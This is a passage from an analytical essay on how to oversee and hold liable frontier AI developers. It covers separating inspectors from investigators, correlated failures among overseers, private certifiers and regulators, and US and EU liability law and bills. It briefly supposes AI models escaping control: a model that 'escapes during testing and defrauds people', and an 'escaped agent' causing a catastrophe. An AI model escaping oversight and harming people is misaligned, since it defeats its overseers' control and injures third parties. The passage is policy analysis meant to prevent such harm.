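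Both approaches also depend on politics. Weil's plan requires legislators to expand liability, although he concedes that they usually restrict it. The regulation his critics favor requires Congress to create a capable regulator and keep it independent of the firms it oversees. Someone who agrees with Weil about how well each approach would work could still support regulation because they think it is more likely to pass.

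## Several overseers instead of one

A regulator can fail even if it has good rules. It may misjudge a risk, employ too few inspectors, or start to serve the firms it oversees, a problem economists call capture. A second overseer may help in each case, but it helps less if the same error, budget cut or bribe would make both fail.

### Inspecting before an accident and investigating afterwards

*The Public Management of Risk* (Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet, 2010) asks whether the body that inspects a firm before an accident should also investigate afterwards. In the paper's model, the firm conceals whether it took care and how much money it could spend on bribes. The state cannot seize anything from the firm after an accident, so it offers the firm a reward for avoiding one. The reward could be cash, lighter rules or easier permits later. The firm loses the reward if an inspector reports that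 it was careless.

Let ψ be the cost of care, π<sub>1</sub> and π<sub>0</sub> the probabilities of avoiding an accident with and without care, and *q* the chance that inspectors catch a careless firm. The smallest reward that makes care worthwhile is

*t* = ψ / (π<sub>1</sub> − π<sub>0</sub> + *q*π<sub>0</sub>)

Suppose the AI firm in the running example had no assets to seize and could choose only basic or high care. Without inspections, the reward would have to be about $526bn a year. If inspectors caught half of all careless firms, about $9.9bn would be enough. But a careless firm would then have a strong reason to bribe the inspector, because it would lose a lot from an honest report.

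The state can prevent this by paying inspectors well for the evidence they report. Suppose a smaller firm would lose $100m on average if an inspector reported its carelessness. It would pay up to $100m for his silence. The inspector has to hide the money, which gets harder as the sum grows, so say a bribe of *b* million dollars is worth only *b* − *b*²/400 million to him. A bribe of $100m is then worth $75m to him, and a bribe of $125m is worth about $86m.

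If one body both inspects firms and investigates accidents, a careless firm can pay the $100m bribe whatever happens later, because the same officials would handle any investigation. The state must therefore pay the inspector $75m to keep him honest. Suppose instead that a separate body investigates accidents, and that the firm has a one-in-five chance of an accident that leads investigators to uncover both its carelessness and the bribe. The bribe would achieve nothing in that case, so the firm offers to pay only if that doesn't happen. It can then offer $125m, which still costs it $100m on average. A $125m bribe is worth $86m to the inspector, so a four-in-five chance of it is worth about $69m, and the state can keep him honest for about $6m less.

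The saving arises because each extra dollar of a bribe is worth less to the inspector than the one before. If *B* is the firm's average gain from silence, *k*(*b*) is the value of a bribe *b* to the inspector, and α is the chance that no investigation succeeds, then the necessary pay falls from *k*(*B*) to α*k*(*B*/α).

Separation also makes investigations more likely. If all officials were honest, the state in this model would never investigate an accident, because the firm would have nothing left to lose. It wouldn't investigate with a single corruptible body either. With separate bodies, investigations are worth their cost because they make bribes harder to arrange. Inspections before accidents also become more frequent if each has only a modest chance of detecting carelessness. Society gets the same care from the firm at a lower total cost.

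Canada's Department of Transport once set aviation safety standards, licensed airlines, ran airports and investigated crashes. Worries about the department's independence led the government to create a separate Canadian Aviation Safety Board. The US Department of Energy, by contrast, merged its offices for safety policy and safety oversight, and Hiriart and her co-authors doubt that this was wise. An agency that approved an AI model would likewise have a reason to play down evidence that the approval was a mistake, even without bribery.

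### Where separation stops helping

Splitting oversight among several agencies has no benefit if officials are honest, or if a bribe loses the same share of its value whatever its size. Setting up a new agency also costs money, possibly more than the split saves.

The model assumes that the two bodies don't conspire and that the firm expects the investigators to be honest. If the firm could bribe the investigators too, the state would have to pay both bodies to resist bribes. Hiriart and colleagues find that two separate bodies can still be better than one if inspections before accidents are frequent enough, since the state then seldom needs the investigators.

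For AI, the rarity of catastrophes is a bigger difficulty. Under basic care, the firm in the running example has only a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, so even investigators who always uncovered the truth would lower the pay the inspector needs only from $75m to $74.7m. If they instead investigated near misses that had a 10% chance of happening each year, the pay would fall to $72.2m. An accident board for AI would therefore need the power to investigate near misses.

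*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) shows that dividing tasks among regulators can limit their freedom to collude with a firm. In their model, each regulator learns something different about the firm and doesn't know what the other has learned, which makes secret bargains less efficient. This suggests dividing AI oversight by subject as well as by time, with one agency testing what a model can do and another checking how well the developer protects it from theft.

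Dividing oversight among several regulators also has drawbacks. Martimort (1999), in *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, finds that two regulators leave the firm with less profit from its private information than one would, but also produce a less efficient result. Where institutions are weak, several officials may each demand a bribe, and the total can exceed what a single official would demand.

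An outside critic with no official powers can sometimes serve as a second overseer. In *The Politics of Government Decision Making*, Laffont and Tirole (1988) consider a regulator that may side with the industry but has to hold a public hearing, where advocacy groups can try to change the proposed rule. How well this works depends on what those groups can find out.

### How much a second check adds

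Honest overseers can also miss dangers. Suppose two overseers each miss 20% of dangers. If their failures are independent, 4% of dangers (20% of 20%) get past both.

Now suppose a quarter of each check's failures have a shared cause. That cause makes both checks miss the same 5% of dangers. Each check misses another 15% for its own reasons, and those failures overlap for about 2% of dangers. In total, about 7% of dangers get past both checks.

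| Number of checks | Dangers missed if failures are independent | Dangers missed if a quarter of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 20% |
| Two | 4% | 7.3% |
| Three | 0.8% | 5.3% |
| Four | 0.2% | 5.1% |

Three checks that share a weakness miss more problems than two independent checks, and adding more checks with the same weakness doesn't bring the miss rate below 5%.

Overseers of AI firms could easily fail for the same reasons. If a regulator, an insurer and a certifier all use the same evaluations, a model that passes them by mistake gets past all three. They may also hire from the same small pool of experts. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) warn in *Both eyes open* that people who move between AI companies and their regulators may fall into group-think about the risks. And if every overseer relies on data from the developer, one misleading report can deceive them all.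 AI tools could also cause shared failures if several auditors used the same faulty model to examine developers' systems.

Having several overseers helps more if they use different methods. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, imagine seven private regulators of facial recognition. Three audit the data used to train the system, three run statistical tests on its results, and one asks panels of ordinary people to judge whether it treats groups fairly. An error that escapes an audit of the training data might still show up in the results.

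### Licensed private regulators

Hadfield and Clark want governments to license such private regulators, which could be companies or non-profits, and to require every AI developer to hire one. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would also have to hire one. The government would set the outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and the private regulators would work out how to achieve them. Developers could switch between regulators, which would compete on cost and efficiency. The government would check the regulators' results and could suspend or revoke their licences.

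In one of Hadfield and Clark's examples, on biological weapons, a government panel of experts would license a red-teaming company only if its tests justified high confidence that a model would not help terrorists make dangerous toxins. The panel would keep reviewing the company's methods as knowledge improved. Hadfield and Clark hope a guaranteed market would attract investment in better testing tools, which they think governments are poorly suited to develop.

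Outcome targets work well for car accidents, which happen often enough to measure. For catastrophes, a clean record is weak evidence of safety, because a private regulator that let five AI firms stay at basic care would still have about a 60% chance of going ten years without a catastrophe. The panel in the toxin example would therefore have to judge the testers' methods, which requires much of the expertise that governments lack. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would need to recruit technical experts.

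Hadfield and Clark also argue that a government can oversee five or ten regulators more easily than 1,000 companies. This advantage disappears for frontier AI, which has only a few developers. They warn that two or three developers may be too few to support competing regulators. A regulator with one large customer has a strong financial incentive to pass it. Regulators licensed in several countries would have more customers, and governments could cap each regulator's market share and make switching between regulators easier.

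Private oversight has failed badly when governments neglected their part. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American credit rating agencies had legal protection from liability for their errors, and no government body formally oversaw them. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the Federal Aviation Administration had too little money to supervise Boeing properly, as government inspectors had repeatedly reported.

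### Certification in return for legal protection

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version. A government commission would license several private certifiers, which would set safety standards and audit developers every year. Nobody could sue a certified developer under tort law for harm that users caused by misusing its models. Ball compares AI to the telephone network, since people who lose money to phone fraud cannot sue the phone company. A developer would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The protection would never cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, such as when a model escapes during testing and defrauds people.

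The effect on care depends on the certifier's standard and the firm's wealth. Suppose that every catastrophe in the running example comes from misuse, and that certifiers can tell exactly how much care a firm takes. The certificate then works like a negligence standard that firms know in advance. Each firm compares the cost of the required care with what it would spend on care and expect to pay in damages without a certificate.

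| Firm's assets | Care without certification | If certificates require moderate care | If certificates require high care |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300bn | Basic | Moderate | Basic (declines the certificate) |
| $800bn | Moderate | Moderate | High |
| $1,000bn | High | Moderate | High |

A moderate standard makes the poorest of these firms more careful and the richest less so. A high standard makes only the firm with $800bn more careful. The firm with $300bn would have to spend $5bn a year to escape liability that costs it only $3bn, so it declines certification. Legal protection is worth least to the firms that liability already fails to deter, so a voluntary scheme will have difficulty attracting them. Compulsory certification would solve this, but Ball wants to let developers choose between certification and ordinary liability, to test which works better.

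He also suggests a compromise in which the protection covers only smaller incidents, such as those causing less than $500m of property damage. Above that limit, the law could presume that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the victims proved otherwise, or it could remove the protection altogether. With the protection removed, developers would take the same care to prevent a $1,000bn catastrophe as they would without certification.

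Competing certifiers might also attract customers by being lenient. If one accepts moderate care and another demands high care, the firm with $1,000bn saves $3bn a year by choosing the lenient one. Ball's unusual answer is that the commission can revoke the licence of a certifier it finds negligent, and every developer with that certifier's approval then loses its protection. Each developer therefore has a reason to avoid a certifier known to be lax.

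That reason is weak if the commission waits for a disaster. If four other firms use the lenient certifier and take moderate care, the chance that one of them causes a catastrophe is about 1.6% a year. Losing protection for a year would cost the firm with $1,000bn another $3.5bn, so the threat costs it only about $56m a year on average. The commission would therefore have to catch lenient certifiers through its own audits. It might also hesitate to revoke a licence if doing so would expose most of the industry to lawsuits.

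### Paying the people who check

Bova and his co-authors study how a government should pay private regulators. They use a model from evolutionary game theory, in which players gradually copy strategies that have worked well for others. A regulator can spend 1 on good detection, or spend nothing and detect nothing. A good regulator catches an unsafe company 60% of the time. Companies see which kind of regulator they face before they decide whether to be safe.

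Paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch fails because companies behave safely when they face a good regulator. That regulator then has nobody to catch and never recovers its investment. Regulators learn to stop investing, and the companies become unsafe again.

Bova and colleagues recommend paying every regulator in advance and taking the money back if it misses unsafe conduct that it should have found. With a payment of 1.2, the two methods give regulators these average profits:

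| How companies behave | Bounty: good regulator | Bounty: poor regulator | Payment in advance: good regulator | Payment in advance: poor regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe only under a good regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

Payment in advance makes investment worthwhile in the first row, where good regulation changes what companies do. In the second row, poor regulators earn more, so a long period of safety can make regulators complacent. If *c* is the extra cost of being a good regulator and *p* is the chance that a poor one detects unsafe conduct, the payment must exceed *c*/(1 − *p*²). That threshold is *c* if poor regulators detect no unsafe conduct and about 1.33*c* if they detect half of it.

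A very large payment would keep regulators investing even where risks are low and society would prefer companies to move faster. In the same model, a single government regulator with equally good detection deters more unsafe conduct but slows many more companies that pose little danger.

The method depends on someone finding what the private regulators missed. Bova and his co-authors give this job to the government, which must monitor AI companies independently. But the government might not learn that a regulator missed a catastrophic risk until the disaster happens. Taking back the regulator's fee would then be a trivial penalty compared with the harm, and the regulator, like the firm, could not pay for the rest of the damage. To catch such failures earlier, the government would need to repeat a sample of the regulators' tests, or plant known flaws to see whether the regulators find them.

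The simulations also involve 50 regulators and 50 AI companies, far more than frontier AI is likely to have, and they leave out regulatory capture. Bova and his co-authors expect companies to pay more to regulators that judge them favourably, which would work against the government's payments. They warn that a company hoping to be first in a valuable market might reward its regulator more generously than the government does.

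### When more safeguards make things worse

Every overseer costs money and takes up the time of a developer's safety staff. In the earlier table, when the checks share a weakness, adding a second lowers the rate of missed dangers by almost 13 percentage points, while adding a third lowers it by only 2 more. If the third check costs as much as the second, it is much harder to justify.

Overseers may also make conflicting demands. A safety agency might tell a developer to keep full records of how people use its models, while a privacy agency tells it to delete them. Someone has to decide which rule prevails, or the developer will follow whichever suits it. Hadfield and Clark add that a more complicated system may be less transparent and give dishonest firms more gaps to exploit.

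When overseers share responsibility, each may relax and expect another to catch what it misses. Suppose two inspectors each miss 40% of dangers instead of 20% because they relax, and a quarter of their failures still share a cause. Together they miss about 19%, almost as many as the 20% that one careful inspector would miss alone. Dividing tasks clearly reduces the temptation to relax, because each inspector knows which failures will be its fault, but it also means that only one inspector looks at each danger.

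A developer that trusts its safeguards may take more risks. If a second check lowers the share of dangers that get through from 20% to 7.3%, but the developer responds by releasing three times as many risky systems, slightly more dangers get through than before. Bova and his co-authors similarly fear that weak oversight could act as a "smokescreen" that discourages politicians from intervening when they most need to.

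### Which overseers to combine

The main kinds of overseer differ in what they can see, when they act and what would stop them from working.

| Overseer | What it sees | When it acts | What would disable it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | Applications, audits and claims from its customers | Before it sells cover and at each renewal | Low limits on cover, no past claims to learn from, or too little capital |
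| Court | Documents and witnesses that it can compel | After harm, often years later | Settlement, harm that nobody can trace, or a disaster that bankrupts the firm |
| Certifier | Whatever its standard covers and the firm discloses | Before it issues a certificate and at each audit | Dependence on fees, or competition from lenient rivals |
| Government agency | Whatever the law lets it demand from any firm | Before release, or whenever it inspects | Capture, budget cuts, or a shortage of experts |
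| Whistleblower | What staff know and managers may be hiding | At any time | Fear of dismissal, confidentiality agreements, or shares in the firm |

Courts can force a developer to hand over documents it withheld from everyone else, a power that is hard to replace, but they may hold the wrong company liable. Ball notes that victims tend to sue whichever company has the most money, which in AI will often be the developer of the underlying model even if another firm used it carelessly. He adds that by most estimates only about half of the money paid in tort cases reaches the victims, which makes courts an expensive way to oversee firms.

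Whistleblowers can report a danger before anyone is hurt. An employee who knew about the Medicare breach, for example, could have told Australian officials months before they learned of it. But employees may misunderstand what they have seen, and they have no power to halt a release. Their reports are useful only if an agency, board or court will investigate them and can act on the findings.

Tomei and colleagues would add as overseers corporate customers, which can set safety standards for what they buy, and investors, who can examine a developer's risks before investing. But neither group has much reason to worry about harm to third parties.

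Insurers and certifiers are probably a poor pair of overseers, because both depend on the developer's disclosures and are likely to use the same tests. Suppose a certifier misses 20% of dangers. Adding an insurer that also misses 20%, half of them for the same reasons as the certifier, lowers the share that goes undetected to 11%. Adding a whistleblowing channel that misses 50%, but for unrelated reasons, lowers it to 10%. A legislature choosing a second overseer should therefore look first for one with different sources of information, even if it is less accurate on its own.

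## What current and proposed laws make AI developers pay for

Neither American nor EU law requires AI developers to insure against a catastrophe or to hold enough assets to pay for the damage. Under both, victims mostly have to sue afterwards, and developers can be fined for breaking safety rules. A revised EU directive on defective products applies from December 9, 2026. American legislators have proposed bills that would increase developers' liability, and one bill that would remove most of their liability for the largest disasters.

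### Defective products in American courts

A victim in the United States can argue that the developer was negligent, that its product was defective, or both. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey 2024) describes three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the blueprint, such as a hairline crack in one bottle, and the maker pays for the harm no matter how careful the maker was. A design defect is a fault in the blueprint, and most courts ask the jury to weigh the design's benefits against its risks. The third kind is a failure to give reasonable warnings.

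A misaligned model departs from what its developer intended, but every copy has the same flaw, so a court would probably treat the flaw as a design defect. The jury would then apply a test much like Hand's formula for negligence. For a catastrophe, "strict" product liability may therefore be little stricter than negligence. Its main advantage for victims is that they can focus on the model's flaw instead of reconstructing how the developer worked. The developer's duties also continue after the sale, even if it tested the model before release.

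Courts have traditionally excluded services and intangible things from product liability. Sharkey, a law professor, thinks they should instead ask whether something exposes society to grave and widespread harm, which would make AI a product. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerned a teenager who killed himself after using a chatbot app. In May 2025, a federal judge ruled that the app was a product for the purposes of claims about its design. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court will rule on the case.

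Product liability mostly covers physical injury and property damage. Suppose American courts would compensate only $600bn of the $1,000bn catastrophe in the running example, because the rest is lost business. A strictly liable firm with $1,000bn in assets would then expect to pay $6bn a year under basic care, $4.4bn under moderate care and $5.3bn under high care, so it would choose moderate care. A firm with $200bn in assets would still choose basic care.

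### When a criminal misuses the model

American courts can hold a company liable for someone else's crime if that crime was the foreseeable danger the company should have guarded against. If a terrorist builds a weapon with a model's help, the developer could therefore be liable even if it argues that the terrorist caused the harm.

The outcomes of two lawsuits over terrorist attacks depended largely on whether the danger was foreseeable. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), a federal appeals court rejected claims against companies that made ammonium nitrate, the fertiliser used in the Oklahoma City bombing. It held that the bombers' crime broke the causal link between the companies' conduct and the deaths. But in 2003 a federal judge let victims of the September 11 attacks proceed with claims that Boeing had designed its cockpit doors badly, because it was foreseeable that hijackers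 might get into a cockpit.

An AI developer that tests whether its model can help make biological weapons would find it hard to argue in court that such misuse was unforeseeable. OpenAI's June 2026 report on its model and biological threats, for example, would be useful evidence for a plaintiff. This legal risk gives developers another reason not to look for dangers, unless courts also penalise them for failing to look.

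Sharkey relies on a 2019 Supreme Court case, *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries*, in which a turbine maker had a duty to warn about asbestos parts that others added later. She suggests that the maker of an image generator might also have to warn or build safeguards once it learns that people are adapting its product to make sexual images of children. The comparison is imperfect because the Court limited its rule to products that require the dangerous part, and no image generator requires abusive training material.

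If courts excused developers from liability for all criminal misuse, developers could take much less care. Suppose misuse accounts for half of the catastrophe risk at every level of care. The firm with $1,000bn would then expect to pay a total of $5bn a year under basic care, $4bn under moderate care and $5.25bn under high care. It would choose moderate care over high care, even though it could pay for all the harm.

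### Passing the bill to customers

A developer can also use contracts to shift liability to the businesses that build on its model. One common term caps what the developer owes these customers, often at about a year's fees. Another, an indemnity, requires the customer to cover the developer's costs when outsiders sue the developer. Neither term binds the outsiders, because they never signed the contract.

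A customer's promise to indemnify a developer is worth only what the customer can pay. If the customer has $1bn in assets and the developer has $200bn, the developer still has about $199bn at stake in a catastrophe. The indemnity matters much more for ordinary accidents, which the customer can cover in full.

Making customers pay for ordinary accidents can still weaken the developer's reason to prevent a catastrophe, because some research reduces both risks. In the earlier example, a developer with $200bn saved $3bn a year through a project that halved both risks, and $2bn of that came from ordinary accidents. If customers paid for those accidents, the developer would save only $1bn a year, unless customers could recognise the safer model and would pay more for it.

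### Europe's new rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly classifies software, including AI systems, as a product, while American courts are still debating the question. A developer must pay for harm caused by a defect, even without negligence. The directive covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026, and older products stay under the 1985 rules. Those rules let member states cap a producer's total liability for injuries from identical products at €70m or more, an option the new directive removes.

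Several of its provisions make it easier for victims to win. A court can order a developer to disclose evidence. It may also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true. The developer can try to rebut the presumption. A criminal's involvement does not reduce the developer's liability if a defect also contributed to the harm, and the developer cannot exclude its liability to victims by contract.

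Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive. They can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data that they do not use solely for work. A company whose factory stood idle during a blackout would have to seek compensation under other laws.

Suppose such claims came to $300bn in the running example. Even the firm with $1,000bn would choose basic care if it faced only these claims, because basic care would cost it $3bn a year, compared with $3.2bn for moderate care. If it also had to pay the $600bn that American courts would award, it would choose high care, because its total liability of $900bn would exceed the $857bn threshold.

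A developer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, although member states may restrict this defence. A developer cannot use the defence merely because it didn't look for the defect. But if only developers can do the research that would reveal a new danger, their failure to do it may leave the danger unknown to everyone and make the defence easier to prove.

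The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 to help people who sue over negligence. It would have let courts order disclosure of information about high-risk AI systems and presume that a developer's fault caused what its system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Companies with business losses therefore depend on each country's own law, and developers have less reason to worry about their claims.

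### Fines in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. The state can fine them up to $1m for each violation. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027, with fines of up to $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones.

A $1m fine is one-millionth of the loss in the running example. The firm with $200bn saves a net $3.1bn a year by taking basic care instead of high care, so California would have to fine it for about 3,100 separate violations a year to cancel the saving. The EU's AI Act allows larger fines, up to 3% of worldwide revenue for makers of general-purpose models. For a developer with $50bn in revenue, that would be $1.5bn. To cancel the $3.1bn saving, the fine would have to be 6.2% of revenue, and higher if officials missed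 some breaches.

The American fines mostly enforce disclosure, and they may be large enough for that, because publishing a document costs little. The documents could matter more than the fines if victims use them in court. If a developer promised high care in its framework but took only basic care, the framework would give the plaintiff much of the evidence for their case. But developers write their own frameworks, so they can protect themselves by promising less.

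### Three bills that would expand liability

The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill that the advocacy group Future of Life Institute offered to state legislators in July 2026, would treat every frontier model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. Victims would still have to prove a defect under the state's existing law. Courts would also consider whether people could realistically stop the system, how thoroughly the developer had tested it, and how well its safeguards resisted foreseeable misuse. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model acted unexpectedly.

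Under the bill, developers, distributors and business users whose conduct contributed to the harm would be jointly and severally liable, which normally lets a victim collect full damages from any one of them. They could then sue one another for their proper shares. Any contract that made a customer indemnify the developer would be void. The developer would not be liable if it proved that someone else had caused the harm by substantially altering the model. This defense would not cover changes that the developer should have known its release would make possible, so a developer that publishes a model's weights could not easily blame whoever removed the safeguards.

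Developers would have to keep their test results and records of the model's behaviour for at least six years. If they failed to produce these, the court could assume that the records would have hurt their case. If this raised victims' chance of winning after a catastrophe from 60% to 90%, the firm with $1,000bn would take high rather than moderate care.

The firm with $200bn would still take only basic care, because the bill requires neither insurance nor minimum assets. It extends liability to a parent company that manages the developer's work day to day, but exempts passive investors and lenders. A parent that stayed out of daily management might therefore avoid liability, as the parents of polluting subsidiaries did after *Bestfoods*.

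A 2025 Rhode Island Senate bill, S 358, comes closer to Weil's approach. It would make a developer liable, even if it was not careless, when its model injures someone who was not using it by doing something that would be a tort or a crime if a person did it. The rule would not apply if the user intended or should have anticipated what the model did, so it is aimed at systems that act on their own and leaves most misuse to ordinary law. If an escaped agent caused the catastrophe, the firm with $1,000bn would choose high care and would also consider the remaining risk when deciding whether to run the system. The bill did not pass in that session.

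Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers and forbid contracts that unreasonably limit their liability. Developers could then face product liability even if a state court classified their model as a service rather than a product. The bill will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027 unless the current one passes it first.

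### The Illinois shield

Fortune (2026) reports that Illinois's SB 3444 would free frontier developers from liability for disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do more than $1bn of property damage. The protection would cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that a model helped someone make. The Senate sent the bill to its panel on AI and social media in February (Illinois General Assembly, *Bill Status for SB 3444*, 2026).

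*OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) describes two conditions for the protection. The developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, and it must have published safety and transparency reports. The bill applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations or at a computing cost above $100m, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. A developer could skip the safety protocol for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee a material difference between that model and one it had already evaluated. That would reward a developer for not examining the new model closely.

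The effect on care depends on what courts consider reckless. If they considered basic care reckless but not moderate care, the shield would work like a certificate that requires moderate care. The firm with $1,000bn would drop from high to moderate care, and a firm with $300bn would move up from basic to moderate. If courts didn't consider basic care reckless either, every firm would choose basic care.

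The shield also covers disasters that developers could pay for. Suppose a $0.3bn precaution would lower the yearly chance of a $50bn accident from 2% to 1%. Under strict liability, the firm with $200bn would buy it, because it would save $0.5bn a year in expected damages, but under the shield it would save nothing. The $1bn threshold could also reward a developer for failing to limit property damage, because it could owe the full amount if an accident caused $0.9bn in damage but nothing if the damage reached $2bn.

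| Rule | Who may have to pay | What victims must show | Which harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| American common law | Developer or business user | Carelessness, or a defect if the model is a product | Mostly injury and property damage |
| EU directive | Developer, as manufacturer | A defect that caused the harm, with possible presumptions | Individuals' injuries and their non-business property and data |
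| Future of Life Institute bill | Developer, distributor and business user | A defect, with missing records counting against the developer | Whatever the state's product law covers |
| Rhode Island S 358 | Developer | Conduct by the model that would be wrongful in a person | Injuries to people who were not using the model |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Nobody, if the developer meets the conditions | Intent or recklessness, or missing reports | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1bn in property damage |

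None of these rules caps damages, requires insurance, or makes developers pay for the catastrophe that a near miss might have become. They therefore mainly affect developers rich enough to pay for most of the damage from a catastrophe.

### What developers have asked for

Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it opposed SB 3444, which OpenAI was backing. Cesar Fernandez of Anthropic told reporters that transparency laws should not offer "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability".

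In June, Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, which proposes mandatory risk reports, independent evaluations, and penalties that grow with a developer's worldwide revenue, though it doesn't specify a percentage. Complying with these rules would not give a developer immunity, a safe harbour or a presumption against liability, and federal law would leave claims under state common law in place. The framework does not list insurance among developers' obligations.

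In October someone leaked a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted for congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, replied that the draft preserved state common law on liability and that its threshold for catastrophic risk did not excuse companies from liability. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer on AI, quotes this reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, but still objects that the draft would override other state laws without setting a strong enough federal standard.

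Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed five principles for legislation in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. They cover risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and the pace of frontier development, but none is a liability rule. According to a summary by the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, Amodei also argues that compliance should not shield companies from liability, and that regulation and product liability should work together.

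This combination cost society least in the earlier example of four developers, where a rule requiring moderate care raised the poorest firm's standard and liability led the richer ones to do more. Anthropic's position would preserve liability's effect on the richer firms, while SB 3444 would remove it. But keeping the common law unchanged would require little of developers. Anthropic would still owe damages mainly for proven carelessness or defects, and a rival with $200bn would still gain by taking only basic care wherever regulators failed to prevent it.
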